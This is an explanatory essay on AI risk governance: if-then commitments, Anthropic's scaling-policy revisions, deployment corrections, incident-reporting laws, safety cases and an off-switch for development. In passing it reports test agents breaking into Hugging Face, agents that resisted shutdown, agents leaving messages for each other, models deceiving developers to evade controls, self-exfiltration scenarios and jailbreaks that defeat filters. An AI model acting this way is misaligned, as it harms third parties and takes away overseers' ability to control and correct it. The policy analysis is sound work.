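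The ban is the best example from 2026 of a visible AI failure leading governments to act, as supporters of the warning-shot argument expect, but it was unusually easy to pass. The harm was obvious, and the victims could identify themselves. Few people defended the feature, and companies had little to lose by removing it. Lawmakers also had a bill ready to amend, and they were in a hurry to pass it because the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun in August.

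Rules for agents that break into computers are harder to write. Companies want agents that keep trying when something blocks them, and developers don't yet know how to keep that persistence while reliably preventing break-ins. Unauthorised access is already illegal in many countries. To prevent the next attack, a legislature would have to decide which tests are too dangerous to run, what safeguards the others need and who may stop a test.

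## What must be ready before a failure happens?

People can prepare a response before they know whether they will need it, as in the proposal to stockpile swine flu vaccine. They do the slow work early and leave only the last step until the evidence is clearer. Several proposals for AI similarly fall between preventing every harm and waiting to see what goes wrong. The assumption is that people can respond to a failure in time if they have already built what they need and made most of the decisions.

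### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise made in advance to take a stated measure if a stated danger sign appears. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, worked through the example of a model that could advise a terrorist on making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment has four parts:

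1. **A danger sign**, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here, it is a model good enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
2. **A test** that shows whether a model is close to the tripwire.
3. **A measure.** The company must make sure that determined users can't get such advice from the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights.
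4. **A deadline.** The measure must be in place before the company deploys such a model, or even stores one. If the company isn't ready, it delays.

The test is the hardest part. Ideally, researchers would ask novices to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could allow that. They could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless microbe, but these tasks are slow and expensive to run. In 2024, most testers just asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these probably can't guide a novice through the much harder real task, but a good score leaves it unclear whether the model can.

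The company also needs a safety margin. Suppose it tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. A model might pass the warning level the day after a test, so the company should set that level at least nine months' progress below the tripwire. If the pace of progress then doubles, the same margin lasts only four and a half months, and the company will have to delay by up to four and a half months.

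An if-then commitment mainly shortens the response time and makes it more likely that those in charge will act, because they have already agreed what to do. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree to one, since it requires little beyond testing if the danger sign never appears. But it does little to address dangers that nobody has listed. Karnofsky also thought that harms which build up through many small incidents might be best handled by noticing and reacting to them.

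### What happened when the thresholds came near

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It promised stricter safeguards as its models reached certain levels of ability, and a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In May 2025, it introduced the stricter safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of leading the policy's revision, Karnofsky says he believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

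That revision, on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly. Some later safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

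Competition was another reason. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky added that a company that slowed down alone, without convincing evidence of danger, would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, when it has or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research.

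METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become about 1.9 times as fast, which is very close to that line. The confidence interval covers both sides, so the estimate alone can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Even if Anthropic has, a competitor close behind would release it from the promise to delay. People can therefore still disagree about a danger sign that a company has defined in advance.

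Critics object that companies weaken their promises when those promises are about to become hard to keep. Anthropic's record gives them some support. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace how the exceptions in its safety policy grew. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the third removed the pledge.

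*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, proposes that companies honour the promises they would have made in 2020. Someone writing then might have called for a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that AI has now shown such behaviour, so companies should pause. That warning sign may have been a poor choice, though, since a model that deceives researchers in a staged experiment isn't necessarily dangerous. Revising a threshold after learning more is reasonable, but a company with a valuable new model will find reasons to revise it whether or not it has learned anything.

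Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought honesty about this was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, including the risks of some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

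OpenAI reached one of its thresholds in September 2026, when it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, the company could not develop a model further if the model remained at the critical level after safeguards. OpenAI released Astra with restricted features, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These restrictions could satisfy such a rule if they work well enough, but OpenAI decides whether they do. The restrictions also apply to customers, and a threshold that affects only the public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in a test with some safeguards turned off.

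Other companies' promises are even looser. Stelling and colleagues gave the 12 frameworks a median score of 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, scored 34%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of this weakness by adopting one another's practices.

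A company is more likely to keep a promise if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose a delay would cost a company $500 million, and breaking its promise would cost $100 million in lost customers and staff. A company that considered only money would break the promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which would hardly change the decision. The developer can also revise the framework before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

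*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests that companies could put up a bond and lose it if they fail to act on a danger sign they have named. In this example, the bond would have to be more than $400 million. Someone would still have to decide whether the danger sign had appeared, and with that much money at stake, the company would have a strong reason to dispute that it had.

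### Correcting a model in use

Some dangers will get past every test before release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out what a company can then do:

- block particular users, or allow only approved ones
- limit how often people can use the model
- restrict its abilities, for example by filtering its answers or limiting how independently it can act
- forbid certain uses, such as those where a failure could cost lives
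- withdraw the model completely, which may include cutting its power or deleting it

The right correction depends on the danger. An hourly usage limit can slow a disinformation campaign, but it helps little if a single answer contains the design for a virus. xAI chose badly when it first restricted Grok's image editing to paying subscribers, because the problem was the feature itself, which many of those subscribers could still misuse.

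O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and much of the work comes during preparation. The company decides what will trigger a correction, who can order it, and which corrections should happen automatically because people would be too slow. It writes into its contracts that it may shut the model down. It also arranges a replacement for customers who can't safely do without the model. A hospital, for example, could switch to an older one.

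In one imagined case, criminals use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a more capable one, which then gives out instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The developer considers keeping the service open to approved customers, but the criminals could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone. A company that had planned only for partial restrictions would have to work out a full withdrawal while the instructions were spreading.

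Releasing a model in stages keeps these options open. A company that starts with 1,000 approved customers knows who they are, can warn them directly and cut them off without much disruption. A few years later, the model may be running in thousands of products whose users have never heard of it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. OpenAI needed two attempts to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A company that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all of these options, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan.

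Deployment corrections make it easier to stop a system, and people are more willing to make partial ones because they cost less than a full shutdown. But O'Brien and colleagues designed their plan for models offered to customers, and in July 2026 OpenAI struggled to shut down agents it was running itself. A company needs the same preparations for models it uses internally, starting with a list of everywhere each model is running.

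A company that withdraws a model may also lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want companies and regulators to agree on common rules for corrections.

### Coping with AI that nobody can withdraw

Climate policy distinguishes between reducing emissions and adapting to the warming that still occurs, for example by building sea walls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for AI. Developers and governments can control what AI systems are able to do and who can use them. Adaptation means reducing the harm from an ability after it has spread.

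Bernardi and colleagues expect control to become harder as training becomes cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more people could build one. Controls also block good uses. For example, a model with no information about viruses can't help either a terrorist or a medical researcher who needs it.

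People can adapt at three points, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. To avoid the attack, the manufacturer can make it harder to find out who works there. As a defence, it can train staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant false designs among the real ones, so that buyers can't trust the stolen files.

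Adaptation helps most with undoing damage, which the other measures do little to address. A power company with spare equipment and a repair plan can restore electricity after an AI-assisted attack, and a country can rerun an election that faked videos have corrupted. Defences also give people more time before a harm becomes serious. They work against open-weights models because they don't require anyone to control the model.

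Like the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, these must be in place before an attack and must keep up with AI's progress. Adaptation also cannot replace prevention for the existential risks that worried Bostrom.

### Plans and reports that others can use

Mengesha argues that companies focus their policies on tests and release rules and implicitly assume that these will work. Even very good prevention eventually fails. If safeguards have an independent 99% chance of stopping each serious failure, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63%.

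When a failure happens, several organisations may have to respond together, including AI developers, data centres, power companies and governments. Without a shared plan, they will discuss how to respond for the first time during the crisis. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face spent several days investigating the same attack separately.

Preparation is underfunded because everyone benefits from it but only some people pay. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which players could pay to avert a shared disaster. When players didn't know how much they needed to pay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Anthropic similarly found that unclear thresholds made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to join in.

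Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An authority would describe possible emergencies, such as a model that has copied itself out of a company's control but isn't yet improving itself. Each organisation would then report what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority could look for gaps in these plans. For example, a data centre might plan to wait for the developer's permission before cutting the power, while the developer expects the data centre to act first.

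The registry would speed up decisions and settle who has the authority to make them. It would work best for emergencies that resemble the ones described. Mengesha concedes that AI harms often lack clear categories, unlike nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks.

A plan is useful only if people learn that something has gone wrong. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities:

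| Place | Deadline for reporting | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Enforceable since August 2026 |

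The European deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The act itself requires them to report without undue delay.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the time before that. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule would have saved about a week, but it would not have reduced the much longer delay before OpenAI discovered what its agent had done.

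The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it under this law.

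Incident reporting mainly helps people notice harm. If one company reports that its agents are leaving messages for each other, other companies can check whether theirs are doing the same. But the reports go to governments, so this works only if governments pass on what they learn.

### Permission to continue and the power to halt

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument: that the model isn't capable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

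Requiring a safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. Under an if-then commitment, a company can continue until a test reveals a danger sign, whereas a company that needs a safety case must stop when it can no longer explain why continuing is safe. The difference is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for Anthropic's biology tests. If OpenAI's staff had needed a safety case to continue their hacking tests after the alarm in June 2026, they would have had to explain why agents that had already reached the internet could not do so again.

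A safety case makes it more likely that those in charge will act, because work stops if they do nothing. But a strict regulator could reject every argument, leading to what Wildavsky criticized as "trial without error". A lenient one might accept any well-written document. Anthropic warns that very capable AI systems may produce much of the evidence about their own safety and could manipulate it. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that all leading developers make strong arguments for safety and that outsiders judge them, but it doesn't promise to meet the full standard alone. A legal requirement would remove much of the worry about competitors, at least within one country.

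Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to prepare for a wider halt. In testimony in Canada, published by openparliament.ca, he called for an "off-switch" for AI development, meaning the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict the most advanced development if governments ever decide to. Building the switch would not commit them to using it. His institute has drafted a model international agreement and begun listing what countries would need in order to check that others were complying.

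Bourgon accepts that governments don't have the political will for a halt today, but argues that they could not implement one quickly even if they did. If a failure convinced them tomorrow, they would still have to find out who owned the necessary chips, pass laws and agree on inspections, which could take years. If they had done this work beforehand, most of the remaining delay would come from making the decision.

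The off-switch would help stop dangerous development across many companies, and it would establish who was allowed to order a halt. But a government that could halt AI development could also misuse the power, for instance to protect a favoured company. A halt to new training would not shut down models already in use or recall published weights. And if training kept getting cheaper, more developers could evade the restrictions each year, so governments would have to use the time gained by a halt to make AI safer.
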